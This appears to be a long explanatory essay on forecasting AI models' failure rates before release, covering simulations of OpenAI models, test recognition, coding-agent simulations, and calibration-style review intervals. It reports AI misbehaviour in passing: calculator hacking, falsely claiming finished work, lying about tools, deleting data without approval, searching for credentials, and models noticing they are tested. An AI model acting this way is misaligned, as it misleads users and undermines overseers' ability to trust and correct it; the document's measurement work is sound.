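A forecast can miss because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people hold different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in simulation on conversations from GPT-5.2 and on conversations from its own deployment. Any difference between the two simulated failure rates comes from the change in conversations, while any difference between the simulated and real rates on GPT-5.4's own conversations comes from the simulation environment.

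Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the product. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This implies that the environment alone contributed at least a factor of eight to the error for calculator hacking. Environment error and the remaining error can partly cancel, so a small total error does not show that either was small.

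Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated answers with different software from ChatGPT's. They say they have since fixed this. Engineers can reduce that kind of error, but they cannot prevent errors that arise because users change their habits.

A developer can measure part of the environment error before releasing a new model by simulating the old model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its known failure rates. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 before releasing GPT-5.6 and found a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

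The same simulation can also be used to correct the forecast. For harassment, the simulated rate fell 3%, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4, though both figures were far below the real rates. Applying that 3% fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4, which is much closer than 36.5 to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4. The same correction in all nine content categories would have reduced the median error from about 1.5 to about 1.25. This was calculated after the fact from nine numbers, so it is only a reason to try the correction next time. The correction also cannot help when the environment affects the two models differently.

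### Changes while a model is in use

Failure rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than between adjacent models. Changed system prompts may explain part of this variation, and chance must explain some of it too. The sample for GPT-5.1 contains about 50,000 conversations a week, so a failure with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about five times a week. Under the Poisson model, weeks with three and seven such failures would both be unremarkable. Williams and colleagues dropped the weeks with the smallest samples, which reduces the effect of chance but does not remove it. They left GPT-5.4 out of the comparison because two weeks of data were not enough.

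Even so, the result counts against scheduling reviews only when a new model comes out.

### Revisions to the registered forecasts

Williams and colleagues *preregistered* their forecasts and tests by depositing them in a public archive before looking at the outcomes. They then changed the forecasts, and the results depend on which version one uses.

OpenAI filed the first version of its preregistration on 6 March 2026 and describes this as before GPT-5.4's release. However, the measurement window opened on 12 March, seven days after the release, which implies that the model came out on 5 March, a day before the filing. OpenAI later made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, without changing the categories, window or tests. It first looked at the production outcomes on 21 April.

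They later found two mistakes. Correcting the first, which was in the estimates from hard prompts, made that baseline stronger. The second was a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

The p-values below come from a sign-flip test. If two forecasting methods are equally good, either is equally likely to be ahead in each category. Nine categories give 512 ways to assign the winners while keeping the size of each difference the same. The p-value is the share of these in which simulation does at least as well as it actually did.

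| Version of the analysis | Against the previous model's rates | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the outcomes were known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Almost all of the change in the first column between April and the corrected analysis came from the copying error, a single wrong number that had made simulation look better than the old rates.

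The March forecasts are the closest to real pre-deployment predictions, and they did not clearly beat either baseline. The April forecasts were made blind to the outcomes, which protects against deliberate or unconscious fitting, but a developer deciding about a release in early March would not have had them. Williams and colleagues say the final result against hard prompts is not confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 5%.

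### Looking for failures that nobody had predicted

These scores cover only known categories. For unknown ones, Williams and colleagues registered the upper bound mentioned earlier, and they chose its rate so that their audit would probably detect any new behaviour that exceeded it.

They assumed that the audit finds any new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new behaviours. To keep the chance of missing any of them to 5%, they allowed each one a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. Under the Poisson model, that requires an expected count of about 20, which in 700,000 conversations is a rate of 2.86 per 100,000, or about 0.003%.

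The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new behaviour, which is consistent with the hypothesis. It could still have missed a behaviour that occurs in 2 of every 100,000 conversations, although that would mean 20 occurrences in every million. The assumption about the audit is also hard to verify. The evidence for it, which Williams and colleagues call limited, is that the same kind of audit, applied to a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking before that model's release. They ran this check after they already knew about the behaviour, which was fairly common.

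### Whether models recognise the simulation

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations as tests or real use, to find out whether a model can recognise a simulated conversation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional evaluations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" tended to reveal that the conventional evaluations were tests.

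The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how it might be graded or overseen. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of conventional tests, depending on the type of test. The simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all the measures.

This is good evidence that ordinary chats contain few clues that a model is being tested. Tools are more of a problem. According to a reply in the forum discussion of Williams and colleagues' paper, models mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and this happens in real use too.

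### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's private conversations, but they can run the same simulation on public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues had three newer models answer 100,000 of these. The resulting predictions had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would fail less often, compared with 50% for guessing.

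*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories and found that 95% of the predictions were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. An outsider could use such a forecast to tell a failure that happens once in 1,000 answers from one that happens once in 100,000, but it is too rough for the retailer.

The predictions were much worse in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to *agentic* work, in which a model carries out a task with tools. These categories include lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a job. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors there at about 37 times those in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 over all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, unless the two figures use different kinds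 of average and a few very large errors dominate the 37-fold figure. The weakness is unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because the final answer seldom shows the model's uncertainty.

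Sheahan and Carroll also tried WildChat on 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model judging whether each answer was misaligned. Eleven of these models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the two rankings of those 11 were almost identical (rank correlation of 0.97). They admit that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They had no production rates from the other companies, so they couldn't test how accurate the forecasts would be for those companies' models.

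### Simulating coding agents

A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model run commands on live systems could cause the damage the simulation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the result of each command. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to the coding tool Codex.

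The second model could consult the original task record, a copy of the code from that date, a database of earlier command results and read-only versions of network services. To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the model had none of the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might have done better.

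When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on the model's own tasks, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI predicted more misbehaviour in most categories. The paper does not compare that prediction with GPT-5.5's later behaviour.

The system card for GPT-5.6 comes closer to checking a prediction against real use. OpenAI used simulated coding tasks to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would commit serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. When it monitored its own staff's use of the model, it saw increases "of similar magnitude", but the card gives no figures for them. Some of the simulated tasks came from staff using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not depend only on the old model's traffic. OpenAI also predicts about 30% fewer false claims of finished work in ChatGPT and no calculator hacking. This forecast would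 be useful to check because the earlier one failed badly.

OpenAI repeated the coding simulation for GPT-6 Astra on the 54,218 tasks described earlier. Astra received fewer than half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the share of tasks with minor flags fell from 19.5% to 13.6%. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did, an increase that an average over categories would have hidden.

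The simulation was less convincing than the one for chat. The original records came from a mixture of other models, which showed awareness of being tested in only 0.76% of tasks, compared with the 9.6% already mentioned for Astra's simulated work. Because the models differed, OpenAI gives more weight to the realism test, in which a judge mistook Astra's simulated work for real work 42.6% of the time. The difference in models is a fair reason to distrust the comparison with 0.76%, but Astra may have recognised the simulation even when the judge did not.

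OpenAI later added a simulation of GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of Astra, on 50,319 tasks. GPT-6 Sol received 42 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 66, a difference that chance alone would produce about 3% of the time. As before, both models were simulated. The card's sections on safety and alignment contain no forecast of failure rates in ChatGPT and no check of the forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol.

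## Finding the cause of a discrepancy

OpenAI traced most of its largest forecasting errors to the simulated environment, and the retailer needs to diagnose its 18 false refund messages in a similar way before it sets the next review date. Apart from chance, a gap between predicted and observed behaviour has five possible causes, each with its own check.

| Cause | Check that isolates it | What it implies for the next review |
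|---|---|---|
| The grader changed | Run the current grader on old outputs | Correct the figures and leave the date alone |
| The system changed (model, system prompt or tools) | Run the old and new versions on the same conversations | Write a new prediction for the new version and review it early |
| The mix of uses changed | Recalculate the observed rate for the predicted mix | Update the prediction, and shorten the interval only if the new rate is close to the limit |
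| The prediction was poor | See whether the rate was wrong from the first day and then stayed level | Replace the prediction with the measured rate and keep the interval |
| The same uses fail more often than before | Compare early and recent rates with the grader, version and mix held fixed | Review sooner |

Several causes can operate at once. The grader check should come first, because the other checks rely on the grader's counts.

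### Regrading old outputs

The retailer can keep the first month's conversations with their original grades and later regrade them with the current grader. The assistant's replies are the same both times, so any difference in the grades comes from the grader. With the grader update described earlier, flags in the same 100,000 conversations would rise from 19 to 29, so the retailer should expect about ten extra flags in this month's count.

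The set has to be large, because a random 1,000 of those conversations would probably contain none of the extra flags.

To find out whether the grader has begun to miss failures, the retailer also needs a collection of confirmed failures. If the old grader found all of them, its first score on the collection is automatically 100%. A language model can grade the same text differently on two runs, so the same grader would probably score lower the second time even without an update. The retailer can run the original grader twice at the start to learn how many grades change between runs.

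The standards of human graders can shift as well. An employer can test for this by slipping old conversations, unmarked, into a new batch.

### Comparing versions and dates

To check for a change in the system, the retailer runs the old and new versions on the same 5,000 refund conversations. At the predicted rate, the old version should produce about 10 false messages. If the new version produced 20, the difference would be just large enough to count as a departure at the 5% level. For this comparison, the retailer needs a record of every model version, system prompt and tool. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the retailer can only compare the rates before and after the switch, and anything else that happened on that date will affect the result.

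A poor prediction should be wrong from the first day. If the failure rate was constant during the month, 13 or more of the 18 failures would fall in the second half only 4.8% of the time, so a count that high would suggest a rising rate. But if the rate had doubled halfway through the month, the count would reach 13 only 41% of the time. The retailer therefore needs several months without a clear rise in failures before it can attribute the discrepancy to the forecast with much confidence.

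If the prediction came from a simulation, the retailer can check more quickly by simulating the released assistant on its own conversations, as Williams and colleagues did with GPT-5.4, and comparing the result with the real rate.

### Reweighting by use

Suppose the retailer's prediction assumed two kinds of conversation. Billing chats, in which the assistant only answers questions, would make up 80% of the total and fail at a rate of 5 per 100,000. Chats in which the assistant uses tools, for example to look up an order, would make up 20% and fail at a rate of 30. The overall prediction is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10. (This agrees with the earlier estimate if 2.5% of billing chats and 15% of tool-using chats concern refunds.)

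After release, customers use the tools more than expected, and the mix is 50:50. If the rates haven't changed, the total should be 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 30 = 17.5, close to the 18 observed.

However, this match does not establish that the mix is the cause. The table shows two months with the same mix and the same total.

| | Predicted rate | Month A | Month B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing chats (50,000) | 5 | 3 failures, a rate of 6 | 8 failures, a rate of 16 |
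| Tool-using chats (50,000) | 30 | 15 failures, a rate of 30 | 10 failures, a rate of 20 |
| All chats | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| Reweighted to 80:20 | 10 | 10.8 | 16.8 |

*Reweighting* means applying the predicted mix to the observed rates. For month A this gives 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 30 = 10.8, so the gap almost disappears. The retailer can change its prediction to 17.5 and keep the review date. A change in the mix alone could raise the rate to at most 30, the tolerance limit, which would happen if every chat used tools.

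In month B, most of the gap remains after reweighting. The retailer expected 2.5 failures in 50,000 billing chats and found 8. A count that high would occur by chance in about 0.4% of months. Tool-using chats had 10 failures, fewer than the 15 expected, but a count that low would occur by chance in about 12% of months. The retailer should have someone read the eight billing transcripts before it decides that nothing is wrong.

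Reweighted rates are less precise than raw ones. Billing chats make up half the data in month A but receive 80% of the weight, and the reweighted rate of 10.8 has a margin of error of about 6 either way.

### Inputs, and the relation between inputs and outcomes

Reweighting is a simple case of a general split. The inputs to a model can change, which statisticians call *covariate shift*. The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change, so that the same kind of input now leads to failure more or less often. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the gap between an old period P and a new period Q as follows:

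gap = [E_S(R_P) − E_P(R_P)] + E_S(R_Q − R_P) + [E_Q(R_Q) − E_S(R_Q)]

For the retailer, R_P is the predicted failure rate for each kind of chat and R_Q is the observed rate. E_P, E_Q and E_S are averages over the old mix, the new mix and a shared mix S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both periods. The two terms in square brackets measure the effect of the change in inputs, and the term between them measures the effect of the change in the relation. The shared mix is necessary because rates can't be compared for a kind of input that occurs in only one period.

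Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, change the inputs first and then measure the change in the relation on the new mix. For month B, the choice of mix has a large effect on how the gap of 8 divides:

| Mix on which the rates are compared | Due to the mix | Due to the rates |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, 80:20 | 1.2 | 6.8 |
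| Shared, about 68:32 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Observed, 50:50 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

The rates look almost unchanged in the last row because the rise in billing chats and the fall in tool-using chats nearly cancel. Feng and colleagues also give a more detailed breakdown by variable, which squares the changes within groups so that they cannot cancel. The 80:20 comparison is the best one here because the retailer's prediction was for that mix.

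Real conversations seldom divide cleanly into two groups. Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and give the most weight to the inputs it cannot assign to either group. A kind of use that was missing from the forecast remains a problem, because there is no predicted rate to compare with the observed one.

An apparent change in the relation may be a change in the mix of something that nobody recorded. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment from census data for West Virginia and applied it to Maryland, where its accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. They had deliberately left out education, and people in Maryland tend to be better educated. Their method attributed much of the loss to a changed relation. After they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%. Similarly, if the assistant has always handled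 partial refunds badly and more customers begin to ask for them, it will appear to deteriorate unless the retailer records those requests separately.

Feng and colleagues note that changes in measurement error or in the definition of the outcome can also look like a changed relation. A new model version can have the same effect. The retailer needs to check the grader and the model version before calling the remaining gap real degradation.

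A model can degrade in this sense even if nobody changes it. If a bank starts taking ten days to return payments instead of three, the assistant's old reply that the money has arrived will be false more often. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers trained it on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in the earlier period. The comparison did not hold the mix of patients fixed, so a change in that mix may explain some of the decline.

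### The Epic sepsis model

A dispute about another sepsis model shows how hard it is to settle the cause afterwards. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, supplied the model to hundreds of US hospitals. The model regularly gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100. Epic reported an *AUROC* between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

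*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined the model's scores from 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap mainly to how Epic defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened. Singh thought this definition had little clinical value, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

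Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold and without the tuning that each hospital should do. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes Epic's claim that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might have missed. The researchers had cited the same 183 patients as a weakness, because they were only 7% of those with sepsis. The threshold was within the range Epic recommended, and it could explain many of the false alarms but not the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

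The patients may have differed too. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the model on data from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine hospitals, in which the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

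A change in patients can alter the model's behaviour. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The study did not measure accuracy, and the pandemic came too late to explain the 0.63.

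The best evidence about the definition comes from regrading. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, took scores from 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan and changed only which scores counted:

| Scores counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
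| Scores before staff ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 |

Changing the counting rule alone produced a larger difference than the one in dispute. This makes the definition a plausible cause of most of the gap, but does not prove it, because Kamran and colleagues did not have Epic's original data. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis came from doctors who already suspected it. Earlier scores also use less data, which explains some of the fall to 0.47. The performance of a basic model that ignored doctors' orders fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51.

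Epic released a second version in 2022. Hospitals train it on their own patients, and it uses Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. Becker's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that Epic began work on it in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared. Epic's prediction was fairly accurate this time. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, against Epic's 0.83 to 0.86. They also checked that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the new model was introduced. A change would have suggested that alerts were prompting doctors to order the tests and drugs that help define a case. But at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still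 using the first version in August 2025.

The definition of sepsis still matters for the second version. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 for one set of its scores graded under three definitions. The researchers collected the scores for more than five months without showing them to clinicians. They kept the model unchanged and found no drift from week to week, so a hospital that switched definitions during that period would have seen a change in accuracy unrelated to the model. A silent trial like this would have exposed the first version's problem before anyone relied on it. More frequent reviews later would have been a poor substitute, since the problem was there from the start.

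### Explanations found after the event

A developer with five causes to choose from can explain away almost any miss. In month B, for example, a retailer that wanted to blame its customers could choose the 50:50 comparison and attribute 7.5 of the 8 extra failures to the mix. It could also divide its traffic by country, hour or product until one division happened to remove the gap.

The retailer can largely prevent this by naming the checks in the prediction. Before release, it writes down the kinds of use, the predicted rate for each, the mix it will use for the comparison and the outputs it will regrade. It also records that any gap left after these checks counts as degradation until somebody shows otherwise. The Basel rules put a similar burden of proof on banks in the yellow zone.

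Some causes, such as a payment outage, are impossible to foresee, so the retailer should consider new explanations but test them on new data. If an outage caused the extra failures, the rate should return to 10 next month. If the mix of chats caused them, billing chats should keep failing at about 5 and tool-using chats at about 30, whatever the mix is. The retailer should not lengthen the interval because of a new explanation until next month's data are in.

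No explanation changes the comparison with the tolerance limit, which applies to the raw rate.

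## Rules for lengthening or shortening the interval

After the retailer explains the gap between its prediction and the observed rate, it has to choose the date of the next review. Calibration laboratories have made this kind of decision since the late 1950s.

### How laboratories adjust an instrument's interval

In the 2022 edition of their guidelines, ILAC and OIML describe four main methods and allow other statistical approaches. They do not think any one method is best for every instrument.

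The *staircase* method uses only the latest calibration. If the instrument's error is within a chosen percentage of the maximum permissible error, the laboratory lengthens the next interval or leaves it unchanged; otherwise it shortens the interval. The 2007 edition by ILAC and OIML gave 80% as an example but called for shortening the interval only when the error exceeded the full permissible amount. An instrument at 90% therefore presumably kept its interval under that edition, whereas under the newer wording the laboratory would shorten it.

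An instrument's error is its distance from a reference value. The retailer's closest equivalent is the distance between the observed and predicted rates, measured as a share of the distance between the prediction and the tolerance limit. With a prediction of 10 false refund messages per 100,000 conversations and a limit of 30, the second distance is 20. An observed rate of 18 is 8 above the prediction, or 40% of that distance, so a staircase set at 80% would lengthen the interval. Comparing the observed rate itself with 80% of the limit, which is 24, would be a mistake, because the retailer would then shorten the interval for Assistant A from the first section after every review, even though that assistant makes exactly 25 errors every month.

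To use a *control chart*, the laboratory plots all of an instrument's past results against time, calculates the drift and the scatter around it, and works out how long the instrument should stay in tolerance. This requires considerable knowledge of how the instrument varies.

The *time in use* method measures the interval in hours of operation instead of months. It suits thermocouples used at extreme temperatures and standard lamps, which drift as they burn, but not equipment that deteriorates on the shelf. The laboratory also can't predict when the next calibration will be due.

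*In-service checks* are the frequent "black box" tests described in the first section. The black box may itself change, so the 2022 text adds that the laboratory must choose a recalibration interval for it too. The retailer's monthly grader is a check of this kind, and regrading old conversations recalibrates it.

ILAC and OIML rate the methods as follows:

| Method | Reliability | Effort | Availability of the instrument |
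|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Control chart | High | High | Medium |
| Time in use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| In-service checks | High | Low | High |
| Other statistical approaches | Medium | High | Medium |

They give no data for these ratings, and the high score for in-service checks holds only if the laboratory has chosen the right things to check.

All these methods need a first interval to adjust. The manufacturer's recommendation is one common starting point, but it may be based on little evidence. Deaver, of the instrument maker Fluke, defends recommending an interval without any analysis in *Calibration Intervals, a Manufacturer's Perspective*. ILAC and OIML advise laboratories to calibrate new equipment more often until they can see a trend. NIST applies the same principle to cast-iron weights. Their interval starts at six months, compared with 24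 for similar weights, and stays at six until the laboratory has data showing that they are stable.

### Why simple step rules miss their target

In the 1960s, technicians typically lengthened an interval when an instrument passed its calibration and shortened it when the instrument failed. According to *Calibration Intervals from Variables Data* (Castrup, 2005), statisticians examined these step rules around 1970 because they wanted to control the percentage of instruments still in tolerance when returned to the laboratory. The desired percentage was called the "reliability target". The statisticians concluded that step rules were not a viable way to control the percentage in tolerance, and later studies agreed.

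If a laboratory doubles the calibration interval after each pass and halves it after each failure, the interval stops growing only when failures are as common as passes. In the long run, half of all calibrations therefore find an instrument out of tolerance. A more stable instrument gets longer intervals but still fails half of its calibrations.

Smaller increases help. If the laboratory adds 10% after a pass and halves the interval after a failure, the long-run share of passes is

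ln 2 / (ln 2 + ln 1.1) = 88%

To hold the pass rate at 95%, nineteen passes must offset one failure, so each pass may lengthen the interval by only 3.7%. The interval then grows very slowly. An instrument that starts at one month and could safely go 2.6 months would need 26 consecutive passes to reach that interval, which would take about three and a half years.

A single pass is weak evidence that the interval is right. If 95% of instruments pass at the right interval, about 90% will pass at an interval twice as long. It makes more sense to estimate the hazard from all the reviews together and calculate the interval from that.

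### The target rule

Suppose the degradation hazard is constant at *h* per month. The probability that the assistant stays within its limit for *T* months is then e^(−*hT*). Setting this equal to the reliability target *R* and solving for *T* gives

*T* = −ln(*R*) / *h*

With a target of 95% and a hazard of 0.02 a month, the interval is 0.0513 / 0.02, or 2.6 months. A 90% target would allow 5.3 months, and NIST's strictest target, 99%, would allow half a month.

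The hazard is harder to find than the target because, as *Reliability Analysis Methods for Calibration Intervals* points out, calibration records never show exactly when an instrument went out of tolerance. A failed calibration shows only that it happened at some point since the previous one. The paper therefore uses *maximum likelihood estimation*, which chooses the hazard that makes the observed record most probable. If 18 of 20 reviews, held three months apart, found the system within its limit, that hazard satisfies e^(−3*h*) = 0.9. This gives *h* = 0.035 per month and, for a 95% target, an interval of a month and a half.

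The retailer has an easier task because its grader reports every month. The retailer can usually date a breach to within a month or two, so it can calculate the breach rate by dividing the number of breaches by the number of months.

### Updating the hazard

Few operators will have 20 reviews to work with. The retailer can start from a prediction of the hazard and let experience correct it, as it did earlier with the failure rate. Suppose it expects one breach in 50 months. A gamma distribution with a shape of 1 and an exposure of 50 months expresses this belief, and the update is

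new hazard = (1 + breaches observed) / (50 + months observed)

After ten months without a breach, the hazard falls to 1/60, or 0.017, and the target rule lengthens the interval by 20%, to 3.1 months. If there was one breach in those ten months, the hazard is 2/60, or 0.033, and the rule shortens the interval by 40%, to 1.5 months.

The asymmetry is reasonable. The retailer's own prediction implied an 83% chance of ten months without a breach, so the retailer learned little when that happened. A breach was less expected and therefore more informative.

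How far either result moves the interval depends on the weight of the original prediction. These three predictions all start at 0.02 a month and 2.6 months:

| Original prediction | After ten good months | After one breach in ten months |
|---|---|---|
| Half a breach in 25 months | 3.6 months | 1.2 months |
| One breach in 50 months | 3.1 months | 1.5 months |
| Four breaches in 200 months | 2.7 months | 2.2 months |

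The retailer should choose the row before it sees the data. Otherwise it can pick whichever row gives the date it would like.

Even then, 0.02 is only an average. Under the middle prediction, the true hazard has a 37% chance of being higher, in which case 2.6 months is too long to meet the target. A more cautious retailer could use 0.046, which it is 90% sure the true hazard does not exceed, and shorten the interval to 1.1 months.

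The retailer should count a breach only when the assistant has actually degraded. It should exclude cases where a stricter grader pushed the raw count past 30 and cases where the assistant exceeded its limit from the first day, because neither shows how quickly good systems degrade.

### When the failure rate is drifting

The target rule treats degradation as a sudden event that is as likely in month one as in month six, so it doesn't suit a failure rate that rises steadily. For that case, Castrup's paper gives a calculation that uses the measured values from each calibration instead of a record of passes and failures.

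The laboratory fits a line or curve to the change since the previous calibration, plotted against elapsed time, and projects it forward. The interval ends when the probability of being in tolerance has fallen to the target. Waiting until the projected value crosses the tolerance limit would be too late, because the instrument would then have about an even chance of being out of tolerance.

In Castrup's example, data from seven calibrations over two years gave an interval of about 120 days. The projected drift by the end of that interval was about 0.13 mm, with a 95% margin of 0.91 mm. Uncertainty in the projection therefore shortened the interval far more than drift did.

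The retailer can use the same method on the degradation curve it estimated before release, which started at 10 failures per 100,000 and rose by 2 a month. Suppose the monthly rise has a standard error of 0.8. To be 95% sure of staying within the limit, the retailer should plan for a rise of 2 + 1.645 × 0.8, or 3.3 a month. The rate would then reach the limit of 30 after six months, compared with ten months if it rose by 2 a month.

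Here the gap between prediction and observation directly changes the review date. After 18 failures in the first month, the retailer's best estimate of the level was 16.5. The table is based on the assumptions that the level is known exactly and that the standard error for the rise stays the same.

| What the retailer finds | Time to the next review |
|---|---|
| Level and rise as predicted (10, and 2 a month) | 6.0 months |
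| Higher level only (16.5, and 2 a month) | 4.1 months |
| Faster rise only (10, and 3 a month) | 4.6 months |
| Higher level and faster rise (16.5, and 3 a month) | 3.1 months |

In the second row, the retailer's only error was predicting too low a level, but its interval still shrinks by about a third because the assistant is closer to the limit than predicted. If the rate had been flat, the retailer could have corrected the prediction and kept the review date.

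More data can also lengthen the interval without any change in the assistant. If the standard error of the rise fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the interval in the first row would increase from six months to seven and a half.

### The cost rule

A reliability target does not account for the consequences of a breach. Deaver argues that accumulated liability sometimes matters more than the target, since an instrument that goes out of tolerance can spoil every measurement made with it until somebody notices. *Techniques for Optimizing Calibration Intervals*, which concerns US Navy equipment, balances the cost of supporting the equipment against the cost of poorer weapon performance.

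The simplest version of this calculation needs three numbers: the cost *c* of a review, the hazard *h*, and the harm *d* that each month of undetected degradation causes. With a review every *T* months, reviews cost *c*/*T* a month. A breach is about equally likely at any point in the interval, so on average it lasts *T*/2 months before the next review finds it. The expected harm is therefore *hdT*/2 a month, as long as *hT* is small, and the total is

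monthly cost = *c*/*T* + *hdT*/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

*T* = √(2*c* / (*hd*))

If a review costs the retailer $20,000, the hazard is 0.02 and undetected degradation does $500,000 of harm a month, then *T* = √(40,000 / 10,000), or 2 months. Reviews and expected harm then each cost $10,000 a month.

The two rules respond differently when the hazard changes:

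| Hazard per month | Target rule (95%) | Cost rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10.3 months | 4 months |
| 0.02 | 2.6 months | 2 months |
| 0.08 | 0.6 months | 1 month |

When the hazard quadruples, the target rule divides the interval by four, while the cost rule only halves it. The target rule keeps the risk of a breach at 5% per interval, regardless of what the extra reviews cost. The cost rule allows more risk in exchange for fewer reviews, and its reliability drops to 92% at a hazard of 0.08. At a hazard of 0.005, the cost rule is stricter because reviewing every four months costs little compared with the harm it prevents.

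The harm is usually the least certain number, but the square root in the rule reduces the effect of a wrong estimate. If the true harm is $2 million a month instead of $500,000, the retailer should review monthly. Reviewing every two months brings the combined cost of reviews and expected harm to $50,000 a month instead of $40,000, so a fourfold error in the harm raises the total by a quarter.

A more serious problem is that the retailer pays for the reviews, while its customers bear most of the harm from wrongly believing that a refund is on its way. If the retailer bears only $125,000 of the $500,000 and leaves out the rest, the rule gives an interval of four months. The rule also doesn't work where nobody can put a sensible price on the harm, and in those cases a strict reliability target is easier to defend.

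### Proof tests and nuclear surveillance

Unlike most laboratories, process plants and nuclear power stations compare failure rates in the field with the rates their designers assumed.

IEC 61511 is the international standard for automatic safety systems in plants such as refineries. One such system might include a valve that shuts off the flow when a tank is about to overfill. The valve rarely has to operate, so a fault can stay hidden until an emergency. Operators therefore run *proof tests* at fixed intervals to look for hidden faults. If hidden faults occur at a rate of λ per year and the tests are *T* years apart, a simple system will be out of action for a fraction λ*T*/2 of the time. The factor of one half arises for the same reason as in the cost rule.

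Suppose the designer of a valve assumed it would develop 0.01 hidden faults a year and be tested annually. The valve would fail in 1 of every 200 emergencies, which satisfies a requirement of fewer than 1 in 100. If field records show 0.04 faults a year, it would fail in 1 of every 50. The operator could bring the rate back to 1 in 200 by testing every three months.

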